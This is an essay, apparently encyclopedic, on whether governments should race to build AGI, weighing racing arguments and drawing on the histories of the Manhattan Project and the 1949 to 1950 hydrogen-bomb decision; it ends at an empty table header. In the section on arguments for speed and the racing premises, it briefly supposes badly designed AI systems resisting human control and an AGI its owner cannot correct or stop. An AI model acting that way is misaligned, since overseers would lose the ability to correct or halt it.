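# Should Governments Race to Build AGI? The Case for a Manhattan Project or Apollo Programme for AI, and the Case Against

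## What it means to treat AGI as a national-priority race

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds capable humans in all or nearly all cognitive tasks. Some commentators, officials and heads of AI companies want a government, usually that of the United States, to give AGI the priority the US once gave the atomic bomb and the Moon landing, so that it builds AGI before a rival, usually China. Opponents argue that such a race would compromise safety, provoke the rival and endanger even the winner. In 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in an essay that the US government would have to take charge of building AGI. The same year, a US congressional commission called for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime effort that built the bomb.

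### The terms

Definitions of AGI vary widely. OpenAI's charter, as Goldstuck quotes it in *AI is now superior to humans*, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a stricter definition, which requires a system to act on its own over long periods and equal the most competent humans in every cognitive capacity and every field. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, has said that AGI already exists, but his test is much easier to meet. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026), an AI agent would pass it by creating a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars. Huang put the odds of 100,000 such agents building another Nvidia at zero.

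Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean AI far beyond the best humans in nearly every field, but since 29 September 2026 the term has also had a broader official meaning in Washington. In an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), President Trump told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their writing. The order, reproduced in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, keeps the existing legal definition of AI for now. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* (2026) summarises that definition as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals set by humans. This is broad enough to include spam filters, so an American official who promises to lead the world in Super Intelligence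 may mean AI of any kind. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) predicted this confusion when the order came out.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder completely dominate the world. A country with the world's best army does not have one if a rival can still answer an attack with nuclear weapons.

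Racing is a matter of motive as well as speed. Under Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's definition, an actor races to AGI when its main motive in decisions about frontier AI (the most capable systems) is to get there before others. Such an actor avoids any rule or promise that would slow its own work and tries to slow its rival's. American limits on the sale of advanced chips to China fit the attempt to slow a rival, although a government can have other reasons for such limits. A company that hurries a product to market for profit is not racing in this sense.

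### How capable AI is in late 2026

According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), the three big American developers released new flagship models within ten days in November 2026: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, several versions of Google's Gemini 4, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 professional tasks in fields that include chip design, law and finance, but judged it bad at software engineering (*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz found that the model solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what its user wanted (*Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026).

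Whether any of this amounts to AGI became a public dispute on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI launched an earlier version, GPT-6 Astra. The company's president, Greg Brockman, closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Goldstuck reports that when reporters pressed Brockman, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", left it to readers to decide whether Astra qualified, and added that he personally thought it did. OpenAI did not make that claim on its launch page.

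The most striking evidence at the launch was Astra's score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzles that test how quickly a system learns its way around an unfamiliar environment. Astra achieved this with software tailored to OpenAI's models. It scored 62.7% on the neutral set-up that the test's makers use to compare developers, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, called the result a milestone but said that even a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the test's closed puzzle worlds lack the open-endedness of real ones. Much of the disagreement is about which definition of AGI to use. Applying the standard in OpenAI's charter would require an estimate of how much valuable work the system can do better than people. Under Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's standard, a single clear weakness disqualifies the system,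 and regularly misreading a request that any competent assistant would understand looks like such a weakness.

The label "AGI" matters less to the argument about racing than it seems because, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, the target can be any AI powerful enough to give a decisive strategic advantage. No system available in November 2026 has given anyone such an advantage. Alibaba released its flagship, Qwen4-Max, in the same ten days as American developers released theirs.

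### The argument for racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject racing, but before they attack it they rebuild the case for it from what its supporters have written. It has four premises:

1. AGI, or some other very powerful form of AI, is technically feasible soon.
2. Whoever controls AGI while competitors do not gains a decisive strategic advantage.
3. A nation's security and prosperity depend crucially on who gains that advantage.
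4. Some rival is already racing to AGI, or is likely to.

The claim of decisive advantage is based on AGI's economic effects. AGI could do most or all human labour, and large numbers of AGI systems working together could speed up science, engineering and production and improve a government's decisions. A state with a massive economic and technological lead can turn it into a military one. The claim about national security comes mostly from the fear that an authoritarian state could win the race and use its power to spread repression and make it permanent.

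This argument appeals to national self-interest. A moral version would also have to show that the world as a whole does better if the United States wins, for instance because a democracy is less likely to abuse such power. The self-interested version doesn't depend on that claim, so a strategist in Beijing could make the same argument for China.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign numbers to the outcomes of this choice, though only their order matters. A country that races alone gets 4. If neither side races, each gets 3; if both race, each gets 2; and a country that holds back while its rival races gets 0. Each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, because racing gives it 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. So both race and get 2, though both would have preferred the 3 they could have had by holding back together. Game theorists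 call this a prisoner's dilemma. It depends heavily on the 0, which reflects the decisive advantage the rival would gain by racing alone.

The conclusion needs all four premises, and it fails in a different way without each.

If AGI is far off, a government that starts racing now commits money and political support to methods that may be obsolete before they matter. But supporters of racing do not have to be sure of the date, because even a modest chance of permanent domination by a rival within ten years is a reason to insure against it.

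If AGI brings large gains but no decisive advantage, a country that comes second loses money and influence but keeps its independence. The other nations together can still resist the leader, and they have time to catch up. That is still a reason to compete hard, as states do in many technologies. AGI can also give the winner a decisive advantage only if the winner controls it, because a country that cannot correct or stop its AGI has gained no advantage over anyone.

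If the first country to build AGI would gain a decisive advantage, it is hard to deny that other countries' security depends on who wins, because a rival with the power to dominate them is a threat whatever its present intentions. The claim is weakest when the likely winner is a friendly country. A British government that trusted the United States with such power would have little reason to try to build AGI first.

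If no rival is racing, the country can build the same AGI later and more carefully, and rushing does not make it more secure. Evidence can do more to settle whether a rival is racing than it can to settle other parts of the argument, because a rival's budgets and policies are at least partly visible. A rival's choice also depends on what the first country does, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum base much of their reply on this.

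### Three further arguments for speed

Many who favour racing concede that AGI is dangerous and that badly designed systems might resist human control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe three arguments that supporters give for going fast despite these risks.

One reason to race is that the benefits of AGI would come sooner. If AGI can cure diseases and raise living standards, each year of delay leaves people sick or poor who could have been helped. This is a reason to build AGI quickly, but the argument doesn't depend on which country builds it first, and a joint project of several countries would achieve this equally well.

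Another argument concerns alignment, the work of making AI systems act as their makers or users intend. Progress on alignment may depend on access to frontier systems, because results from weaker models often do not carry over to stronger ones. Capable systems can also do some of the research themselves. OpenAI once planned to build an automated alignment researcher at about human level and use it to align more powerful successors. If safety research advances only as fast as the frontier does, slowing the frontier adds little safety. This argument weakens an objection to racing but does not give a reason to race. It also covers only the dangers that a technical fix can remove, and alignment would not stop someone from using an AGI to dominate others.

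The last argument is that AI may begin to speed up AI research. Each generation of systems would help build the next, and progress could keep accelerating in what researchers call an intelligence explosion. Of the three arguments, this one most strongly supports racing, because such acceleration would make AGI more likely to come soon and could turn a lead of a few months into a gap that no rival can close. Without some such mechanism, it is hard to see how any developer would gain a decisive advantage when rivals release comparable models days apart.

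### Races, leads and wide use

Governments use "AI race" to mean at least three different things. In the strict sense, a race has a finish line. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum remark that there is no GDP race, and they would call competition in AI a race only if it could end in a decisive strategic advantage.

A country may instead want to keep a general technological lead, with better chips, stronger companies and more skilled people than its competitors. It can lose ground one year and regain it the next, so it has far less reason to accept grave risks to gain a few months. Or it may want to spread AI through its economy, into factories, hospitals and tax offices. Success then depends on adoption, and a country could do very well with the second-best models if its firms adopted them faster than firms elsewhere.

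Official language blurs these aims. The Trump administration titled its 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race", and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count it among the calls to race to AGI. Yet the plan's three parts, on innovation, infrastructure and international diplomacy, would suit the pursuit of a general lead in AI at least as well as a race to AGI. According to Mondaq, when Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, spoke to the UN Security Council in September 2026, he stressed economic growth, scientific discovery, national competitiveness and the promotion of American technology. A government can want all of these without planning to reach AGI before China regardless of the consequences.

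### What "Manhattan Project priority" can mean

People who invoke the Manhattan Project usually want some of what it had. The comparison combines four measures, and a government can adopt one without the others.

Public money is the most familiar way for a government to pursue such a race, but it matters less for AI than it did for the atomic bomb, which had no commercial market. Estimates put American investment in AI at over $700 billion in 2026. Government funding would add to a very large private sum, and it might do more by paying for what companies neglect, such as safety research or protection against theft.

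Giving a project legal priority for scarce supplies costs taxpayers little. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, a US president can require companies to fill certain orders before all others. Applied to AI, this power could get data centres their chips, transformers and gas turbines sooner, but other buyers, perhaps a hospital or a car factory, would have to wait.

Under central direction, a single authority sets the goal, divides the work and decides which team pursues which approach. The United States in 2026 has several competing private laboratories. A government could direct them by merging them, contracting with them or licensing them, and licensing would need almost no budget. A central authority could also stop a programme that had become dangerous, if it wanted to, whereas a competing firm would have to worry that its rivals would continue.

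Secrecy includes classifying research, vetting staff and guarding model weights, the numbers that make up a trained system and that a thief could copy. Money and direction do not always bring secrecy, since the Apollo programme had plenty of both and NASA showed the landing on live television. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect an AGI race to push its participants towards secrecy, because a lead is worth little if the rival can copy the ideas behind it. In 2025 they saw signs that no such race had begun: government investment was scarce, researchers moved freely between laboratories and countries, and anyone could download the weights of many models. They also see a harm in secrecy that money and supply priorities do not cause, since legislators and outside scientists cannot question a programme they know nothing about, and the public needs some warning if it is to adapt to AGI.

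## The Manhattan Project, 1939 to 1949

The Manhattan Project began as a race against Germany. In December 1938, in Berlin, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann bombarded uranium with neutrons and found that this produced lighter elements. The physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch, who had both left Germany because of the Nazis, worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two and released energy. If each split also released neutrons that split further nuclei, the resulting chain reaction could power a bomb. Physicists everywhere could read the published results, and some of the best worked for Germany.

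### From a letter to a crash programme

In August 1939 Leo Szilard and Eugene Wigner, Hungarian physicists living in the United States, drafted a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt, and Albert Einstein signed it. In it, they warned of "extremely powerful bombs of a new type" and urged the government to secure uranium ore and speed up research on chain reactions. Roosevelt set up a committee. Its first grant, in February 1940, was $6,000, mostly for graphite.

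A month later, in Birmingham, Frisch and Rudolf Peierls wrote a memorandum that had more effect. They calculated that a bomb made of uranium-235, which makes up less than 1% of natural uranium, would need kilograms of it rather than tonnes, so a bomber could carry one. They warned that no shelter would protect people against it. They reasoned that if Germany might be building such a bomb, the only answer was to have one too and threaten to retaliate. Their reasoning contains most of the modern argument for racing to AGI, including the inference that a country must build a technology because a rival might.

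A British committee confirmed the result in 1941 and sent its findings to Washington, where the head of the American uranium committee locked them in a safe. The physicist Mark Oliphant flew over that August to find out why nobody had replied, and persuaded the leading American physicists to take the findings seriously. Roosevelt approved a larger effort in October 1941, two months before Pearl Harbor. In June 1942 he approved a $90 million budget for the coming year, which his science advisers had justified by citing the danger of a German bomb.

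Leslie Groves, an Army engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, took command of the project in September 1942. Its priority rating for scarce materials was then no higher than that of a TNT plant in Pennsylvania. Within days Groves won the right to use the highest rating, the emergency rating, whenever he needed it. The project employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak and cost nearly $2 billion, or about $28 billion in 2025 prices. More than 80% of the money was spent on building and running the factories that made uranium-235 and plutonium. About 4% went to Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico where J. Robert Oppenheimer's scientists designed the bombs.

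### Why money could buy a bomb

The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each took about 0.4% of American GDP at their peak, according to Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*. They wanted to know when spending on that scale could bring AGI within a few years. They first argued that if the US government had put 40% of GDP into military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, it would probably still have had no bomb by 1935, because nobody had discovered fission and nobody could have told the government what to buy.

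By 1942 physicists knew that nuclear fission occurred. Some of the physics was still unproven, and Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first sustained chain reaction only that December. But the remaining doubts were about quantities and methods. The end product was also easy to define. A bomb needed a certain mass of fissile material, brought together fast enough to explode. Engineers could use that mass to work out how large a factory they needed, and it would be obvious whether the bomb had worked.

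In 1942 the project's scientific committee could not tell which method of producing fissile material would succeed, so it recommended pursuing five at once: three ways of separating uranium-235 and two kinds of reactor for making plutonium. Having an alternative also saved the plutonium bomb. Los Alamos had planned to fire one piece of plutonium into another, as in a gun. In 1944 its physicists found that plutonium from the project's reactors contained too much of an isotope that splits spontaneously, which would have set off the reaction too early and wasted most of the material. But they had kept a harder design as a low-priority fallback. This design, called implosion, uses explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides. The first test and the Nagasaki bomb both used it.

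Levin and Maas say a problem has a large "surface area" when it divides into known parts that many people can work on at the same time, so extra funding speeds up the work. When the surface area is small, progress depends on a few people having the right idea. "Runway" is their term for the period in which a massive engineering effort could solve the problem.

### Is AGI at that stage now?

Levin and Maas proposed six signs that AGI had reached its runway. Researchers would have a list of sub-problems that, once solved, would add up to AGI. They would know how performance grows with computing power, data and other inputs. Progress would depend more on capital than on rare insight, researchers could pursue several approaches in parallel, and tests would give quick feedback. Finally, companies and governments would start to act as if AGI were within reach. In 2020 they thought AGI had probably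 not reached the runway yet. No laboratory had raised even a few billion dollars a year, although five technology companies each had annual research budgets above $10 billion and could have paid for a convincing plan.

That last piece of evidence has reversed. Levin and Maas expected a sprint to cost the equivalent of about $80 billion a year, more than private firms could afford, but companies are paying for most of the $700 billion or more invested in American AI in 2026. This is strong evidence that progress has become capital-intensive, but it also makes a new Manhattan Project harder to fund. Levin and Maas pictured a programme with ten to a hundred times the resources of existing ones. Ten times the current American total would be about $7 trillion a year, roughly what the whole federal government spends.

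Feedback is fast when a computer can check the answer, as in programming and much of mathematics, but slow when the test is whether a system can run a long project involving people. Developers can predict fairly well how a model's errors in predicting text will fall as they add data and computing power, but they have no similar way to predict how much of either would produce AGI. Many teams are working on AI, but the leading ones mostly scale up the same family of neural networks. The five methods of 1942 relied on different physical processes, so one could fail without the others failing, whereas a limit on the common approach in AI would hold back most of the field at once.

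AGI falls furthest short on the list of sub-problems. Levin and Maas wanted a goal as clear as detonating a bomb or landing on the Moon, but developers and researchers still disagree about what would count as AGI. Without an agreed definition, a government can hardly work out which problems to solve or what facilities to build.

The behaviour of governments and companies does point to a runway. Gibbons (2026) recalls in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. But such behaviour is weaker evidence now than in 2020, since companies that raise money on the promise of AGI have a reason to sound confident. Governments also misjudge how close a goal is. Levin and Maas give the example of the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the Pentagon's research agency spent about $100 million a year from 1983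 to 1993 in pursuit of what would now count as AGI, with a very primitive idea of what it would take. By their criteria, AI in 2026 is much closer to the runway than it was in 2020, but it does not look like nuclear physics in 1942. A crash programme could make AI much more capable without anyone knowing how far away AGI still was.

### Could the test ignite the atmosphere?

In the summer of 1942 Edward Teller, one of a small group of theorists whom Oppenheimer had gathered at Berkeley, raised the possibility that a fission bomb could ignite the atmosphere. The explosion would be hotter than anything on Earth. If it were hot enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air, the fusion would release more energy, heat the surrounding air and perhaps spread through the whole atmosphere.

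Oppenheimer took Edward Teller's fear that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere seriously enough to raise it with Arthur Compton, who ran the plutonium research. Compton later wrote that it would have been better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity, and that they agreed to go on only if calculation ruled the danger out. Hans Bethe, another of the theorists, soon found errors in Teller's assumptions. The calculation compares the rate at which fusing nitrogen would release energy with the rate at which the hot air would lose it as radiation. If the losses are larger at every temperature, the reaction dies out however hot it starts. Teller and two colleagues set out the fullest version in a secret report of August 1946, by which time the United States had exploded five atomic bombs. They found that the losses were always larger, but added that the argument was complex, that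 it lacked good experimental data and that more work was highly desirable.

Some opponents of AI regulation treat this as an example of the exotic fears that always accompany a breakthrough, according to Mint's opinion column *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer*. The columnist rejects the comparison, arguing that only a few of the bomb's makers took the fear seriously and that Oppenheimer overrode them after reviewing the calculations, whereas all of AI's inventors and leaders admit that it may cause physical disaster. "All" is too strong, but the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have both warned of existential risks.

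The more important difference is how each fear can be checked. Bethe's question was about known particles obeying known laws, so a few good physicists could bound the answer on paper. No comparable calculation exists for whether people would keep control of an AGI, because nobody has equations for what a trained system will try to do. The episode does support one claim made by advocates of racing, that people in a hurry can still stop to examine a catastrophic risk. If Compton remembered correctly, the physicists even had a condition under which they would have given up. But the people who checked the risk also wanted the bomb, and they worked in secret, so nobody outside the project could have told them if they were wrong.

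German leaders faced the same question. In 1942, Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, discussed a bomb with the physicist Werner Heisenberg, who could not guarantee that a chain reaction would stay under control.

### The rival had already stopped

That was one of several reasons why Germany decided in the summer of 1942 not to attempt a crash programme. Its physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the armaments industry needed the labour and raw materials elsewhere. German scientists carried on with a small reactor project. Roosevelt approved the American programme that same summer, for fear of a German bomb.

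The Allies did not know that the German programme was making little progress, and they took risks to slow it. In February 1943 Norwegian commandos blew up the equipment at Vemork that made heavy water for German reactor research. Groves did not set up a unit to find out what the Germans were doing, the Alsos mission, until late 1943. It followed the Allied armies through Italy and France and reached Strasbourg in November 1944. There its chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, read the papers of a leading German physicist and concluded that Germany had no bomb and was nowhere near building one.

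The American project went on. Japan was still fighting, the factories were nearly ready, and Groves had never considered Germany the only rival that mattered. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, later recalled Groves saying in early 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. When Rotblat learned at the end of that year that the Germans had abandoned their effort, he asked to leave. He appears to have been the only scientist who left Los Alamos for reasons of conscience. He wrote that most of those who stayed were curious to see whether the bomb would work, some hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers.

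The original decision can't fairly be called a mistake just because the fear behind it turned out to be false. In 1939 Germany had the physicists, the uranium and the motive to build a bomb, and if Frisch and Peierls had been right about its intentions, the Allies might have lost the war by waiting. A supporter of racing can argue that a country has to protect itself before it knows whether a threat is real. Levin and Maas expect governments to think this way about AGI once they believe a sprint could succeed. The reasoning "If we can sprint to AGI, so can the other side" would be enough for them to start, whatever the other side was really doing.

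The later decisions are harder to defend as insurance. Investigating Germany's bomb effort cost almost nothing compared with building the factories, but the Americans left it late, and the findings made no difference to the programme. *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, argues that the Manhattan Project shows scientists have considerable influence and therefore a heavy responsibility. Their influence seems to have been much greater at the start. Szilard helped launch the project with a letter. In July 1945 he and 69 colleagues signed a petition against using the bomb on Japan without first publishing surrender terms and giving Japan a chance to accept them, but it did not reach President Harry Truman before Hiroshima.

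### Spies and a four-year monopoly

The Soviet Union was not seriously racing during the war either, but British and American secrecy helped draw it in. In 1942 the young physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that British and American journals had stopped printing work on fission. He guessed that the research had become secret and wrote to Stalin. Stalin authorised a modest programme, then ordered a crash programme after Hiroshima. Levin and Maas later recommended looking for similar gaps in publication to detect an AGI sprint.

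By then he had excellent information. Soviet intelligence had known of the British work since 1941, and Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team, later gave it a detailed description of the implosion bomb. Theodore Hall, a physicist still in his teens when he arrived at Los Alamos, and David Greenglass, a machinist there, also passed on secrets, so Soviet officials could compare the accounts. Meanwhile, Groves kept the project secret from people with a claim to know about it. In 1943 the secretary of war asked Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war spending, to leave the project's factories alone. Truman learned what they were for only in April 1945, after he became president.

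The first Soviet bomb, tested on 29 August 1949, closely copied the American implosion design. The CIA had estimated that July that the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953. Historians usually credit Soviet spies with saving the project a year or two. The Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build its own reactors and factories, which took most of the four years between the first American test and its own. Stealing AI model weights might save much more time, because a thief with enough chips could run the model immediately.

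For four years the United States had the kind of lead that advocates of an AGI race want it to gain, but this did not give it a decisive strategic advantage. The American arsenal held nine bombs in 1946 and about fifty in 1948, and the Soviet army remained in the middle of Europe. In June 1948 Stalin blockaded West Berlin although only the United States had atomic weapons, and Truman answered with an airlift. In this one historical case, a monopoly on a revolutionary weapon brought neither domination nor lasting safety, and when it ended the United States turned to the hydrogen bomb. Supporters of racing can reply that an intelligence explosion could widen a lead in AGI, whereas a bomb doesn't help anyone design the next bomb. That may be right, but if AGI differs from the bomb in this way, the Manhattan Project is not a precedent for the advantage they expect.

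### Disputes over the comparison

Rebecca Gibbons argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, though she finds one useful as a warning about concentrated power. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic also make decisions alone that could eventually harm millions of people. But a warhead kills directly and within half an hour, while a released AI model does its harm later and at a distance, when other people use it to attack power grids, for example, or to design a biological weapon. Groves's methods suited a bomb that a few soldiers could guard and that the public never got to use or improve. They offer little guidance on a product that companies want everyone to use.

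Those who defend the comparison could use her warning to argue for a national project, since it would move these decisions from company executives to elected officials. But it would also give a president another immense power. Gibbons notes that polls show most Americans are uncomfortable with a president's sole authority over nuclear weapons, and that some members of Congress want to limit it. The defence works only if a national AI project has more checks than the command of nuclear weapons has.

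The historian Adam Tooze made a different objection in the Financial Times on 2 October 2026. *Against historic normalization* (Tooze, 2026), published the next day, explains that he distrusts such analogies because they comfort people. People cite the Manhattan Project, a story that ended in victory, and say less about Hiroshima and Nagasaki. His column, which Al Bayan published in Arabic as *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* ("AI is not the new Manhattan Project"), adds that the first bombs could destroy cities but not civilisation, and that danger on the scale Silicon Valley now discusses arrived only with the hydrogen bomb.

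Tooze's main point is that the state planned and paid for the Manhattan Project, whereas AI came out of search engines and advertising, and the companies building it now depend on Wall Street. He writes that today's dangerous technologies run on "trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering", and repeats a colleague's observation that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. The Mint columnist also treats government control as the decisive difference, and adds that no war is forcing anyone to hurry.

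Levin and Maas offered an answer to part of this in 2020. They see the likeness in massive funding and strategic urgency, and think a sprint to AGI could be spread over many places and run through private companies with secret state support. The Manhattan Project also used companies. DuPont built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, which also shows how much the incentives have changed. Supporters of a national project could add that they want to end the very private control Tooze describes.

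Tooze argues persuasively that AI would be harder to stop than the bomb, because so many investors would lose money if it stopped. But the Manhattan Project had no shareholders, and it continued after November 1944 even though its original reason had gone. Only one scientist quit. Taking AI out of private hands would remove one pressure to continue, but might leave the others as strong as they were at Los Alamos.

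In *Why would anyone build it?*, Tallarita (2026) looks for those other pressures in Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb. He examines why the bomb's makers kept going although they knew the danger, and finds their reasons eerily similar to those AI developers give now. He concludes that if superintelligence is possible, people will very probably build it. His argument supports using the analogy to predict what people will do, but it gives no reason to want a race.

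The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) also defends the comparison, in *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History*, because he wants for AI the kind of strategic doctrine and arms control that stabilised the Cold War. Tooze would call this consoling as well, since it draws on a race that ended without a nuclear war. Ferguson's answer is that the United States and China do not yet have the doctrine or the arms control.

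## The hydrogen bomb decision of 1949 to 1950

The first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, set off a secret argument in Washington over whether to begin a second crash programme, this time for a hydrogen bomb. American aircraft picked up radioactive debris from the test within days, and Truman announced the news on 23 September. In 1945 most American atomic scientists had expected the Soviet Union to need four or five years to build a bomb, and it took a little over four. But the physicist Herbert York (1975) recalls in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that most officials and members of Congress had forgotten that estimate or never heard it. Many of them had counted on the American monopoly to make up for the larger armies of the communist countries, and the monopoly ended just as communists took power in China.

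Most of the proposed responses extended existing work, such as finding more uranium and building more atomic bombs. The exception was the "Super", which would use the heat of an atomic bomb to fuse the nuclei of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Deuterium was cheap, and adding more would make a larger explosion, so the weapon's power had no natural upper limit. Physicists had worked on the theory for seven years without giving it high priority. According to the Los Angeles Times (2001), even Edward Teller, the Super's leading advocate, had agreed in 1947 to suspend intensive work until better computers were available.

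### The advice against it

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, asked its General Advisory Committee of scientists, chaired by Oppenheimer, whether it should make the Super an urgent priority. The committee met on 29 and 30 October 1949. Eight of its nine members attended, and none would endorse the proposal (General Advisory Committee, 1949). The ninth, Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe. He had written to Oppenheimer that he deplored the prospect of such an effort but could not conclude that the country should refrain from it.

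The committee supported other work on nuclear weapons. It recommended producing more fissile material, adapting atomic bombs for use on the battlefield and continuing with "boosters", atomic bombs that use a little fusion to burn their fuel more efficiently. It also thought an imaginative and concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the Super within five years. York cites this estimate against the later charge that Oppenheimer had exaggerated the technical problems because he had moral objections to the weapon. But the committee warned that only a full test could show whether a design worked. Oppenheimer complained that "there was nothing to crash into". Nobody in 1949 had a hydrogen bomb design that worked even on paper.

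All eight hoped the world could avoid the weapon, did not want the United States to take the lead in developing it, and thought an all-out effort would be wrong at that time. They expected it to have hundreds of times the explosive power of existing bombs and to devastate hundreds of square miles, so nobody could use it on military targets alone. They wanted the government to declassify enough to explain publicly why it would not develop the Super. They disagreed about the terms of that refusal and set out their reasons in two annexes.

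Oppenheimer, James Conant and four others wanted an unqualified commitment never to produce the Super. In the majority annex they called it a possible "weapon of genocide" and argued that its dangers to humanity wholly outweighed any military advantage. They wrote that an American programme would not deter the Soviets from trying to build one, and that if the Soviets used a Super, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. They thought that by holding back, the United States could set an example that limited "the totality of war". They also doubted that the Soviet Union would have the weapon within ten years, but the Soviets built one in six.

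Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi used stronger moral language in the minority annex, calling the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". But they wanted the president to pair his refusal with an invitation to other countries to pledge not to develop the weapon. In the main report, the General Advisory Committee said they would make American restraint conditional on the Soviet reply. Fermi and Rabi thought such a pledge could work without inspectors, because existing instruments would very probably detect another country's test, and the United States would still have its atomic bombs if someone cheated. Their proposal therefore relied less than the majority's on the Soviet Union following a good example.

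### The case for going ahead

Teller's allies included Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez, physicists at Berkeley; Lewis Strauss, one of the five AEC commissioners; and Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy. They argued that the Soviet Union would build the Super sooner or later, and that if the United States gave it up, the country would at best be choosing to become a second-class power and at worst surrendering. They saw no moral difference between developing this weapon and any other. Strauss wrote to Truman in November 1949 that a government of atheists was unlikely to give up the weapon on moral grounds.

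The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, made the military case for the hydrogen bomb in a memorandum of 13 January 1950. They thought the United States would be in an intolerable position if an enemy had the bomb and it did not. They added that the weapon might deter war, and that renouncing it unilaterally would be "foolhardy altruism". But in October 1949 their chairman, Omar Bradley, had told the advisory committee that the bomb's military advantage was mainly psychological.

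Some people supported the bomb with regret. Harold Urey, who had won a Nobel Prize for discovering deuterium, was unhappy with his conclusion but wrote, "I do not think we should intentionally lose the armaments race". He thought Americans would lose their liberties if they lost the race. Arms Control Wonk (2011) calls this the clinching argument. The advisory committee could accept that the Soviets might build a Super, but not that Americans would lose their liberties if the Soviets built one first. In his statement, Urey assumed this would happen without showing how, as did the advocates who talked of surrender.

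### Truman's decision

Three of the five AEC commissioners opposed a crash programme, including the chairman, David Lilienthal. He thought the United States already relied too heavily on atomic weapons, which were losing their value, and that a crash programme would hide this weakness and make it harder to correct. Truman put the question of a crash programme to Lilienthal and the secretaries of state and defence, who met him for about seven minutes on 31 January 1950. In the best-known account, Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, was told that they could, and replied that in that case he had no choice.

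Arms Control Wonk attributes the decision to Truman's doubt that Stalin would show similar restraint. Truman had good reason for that doubt, but his question covered only what the Soviet Union could do, not how long the United States could safely delay its own hydrogen bomb or whether its existing arsenal would be enough in the meantime.

Truman's public order was milder than the argument that led to it. He told the AEC to "continue" work on all forms of weapons, including the hydrogen bomb, as Wadsworth later reminded civil defence directors in *Statement by Acting FCDA Administrator J. J. Wadsworth*. Days after the order, Britain charged Klaus Fuchs with spying. Fuchs had known the American ideas for the hydrogen bomb as they stood in 1946. The Joint Chiefs now asked for all-out development, and in March Truman made the bomb a matter of the highest urgency.

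### The design that nobody had in 1949

During 1950 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and others calculated that Teller's design would need far more tritium than he had assumed. Tritium is a form of hydrogen that ignites more easily than deuterium, the main fuel, but it is rarer, and reactors could make it only by making less plutonium. Even with enough tritium, the fusion would probably die out before it spread through the deuterium. In early 1951 Ulam and Teller proposed instead using the energy of an atomic bomb to compress the fusion fuel before igniting it. A small atomic explosion could then set off a fusion explosion of almost any size.

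This makes it difficult to judge the decision by its results. Truman had urgently ordered a weapon that his scientists did not know how to build, and without the new idea he might have used years of reactor time on a design that failed. The new idea also changed Oppenheimer's mind. At a 1954 hearing over his security clearance, he called the 1949 programme "a tortured thing" and said the 1951 design was "technically so sweet" that nobody could argue against pursuing it. So some of the committee's opposition depended on technical problems that were solved little more than a year later.

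Advocates could argue that the crash programme led to the discovery. York writes that Teller and Ulam had their idea during the final calculations for George, a test the United States added in response to the Soviet bomb. But before the Soviet test, the AEC had already planned to test a booster in 1951, and the advisory committee supported that work. York thinks boosters would very probably have led to the same ideas, though perhaps years later.

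The tests that followed differed greatly in size and kind. Their yields are given in kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT equivalent) and megatons (millions of tons).

| Date | Test | Yield | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
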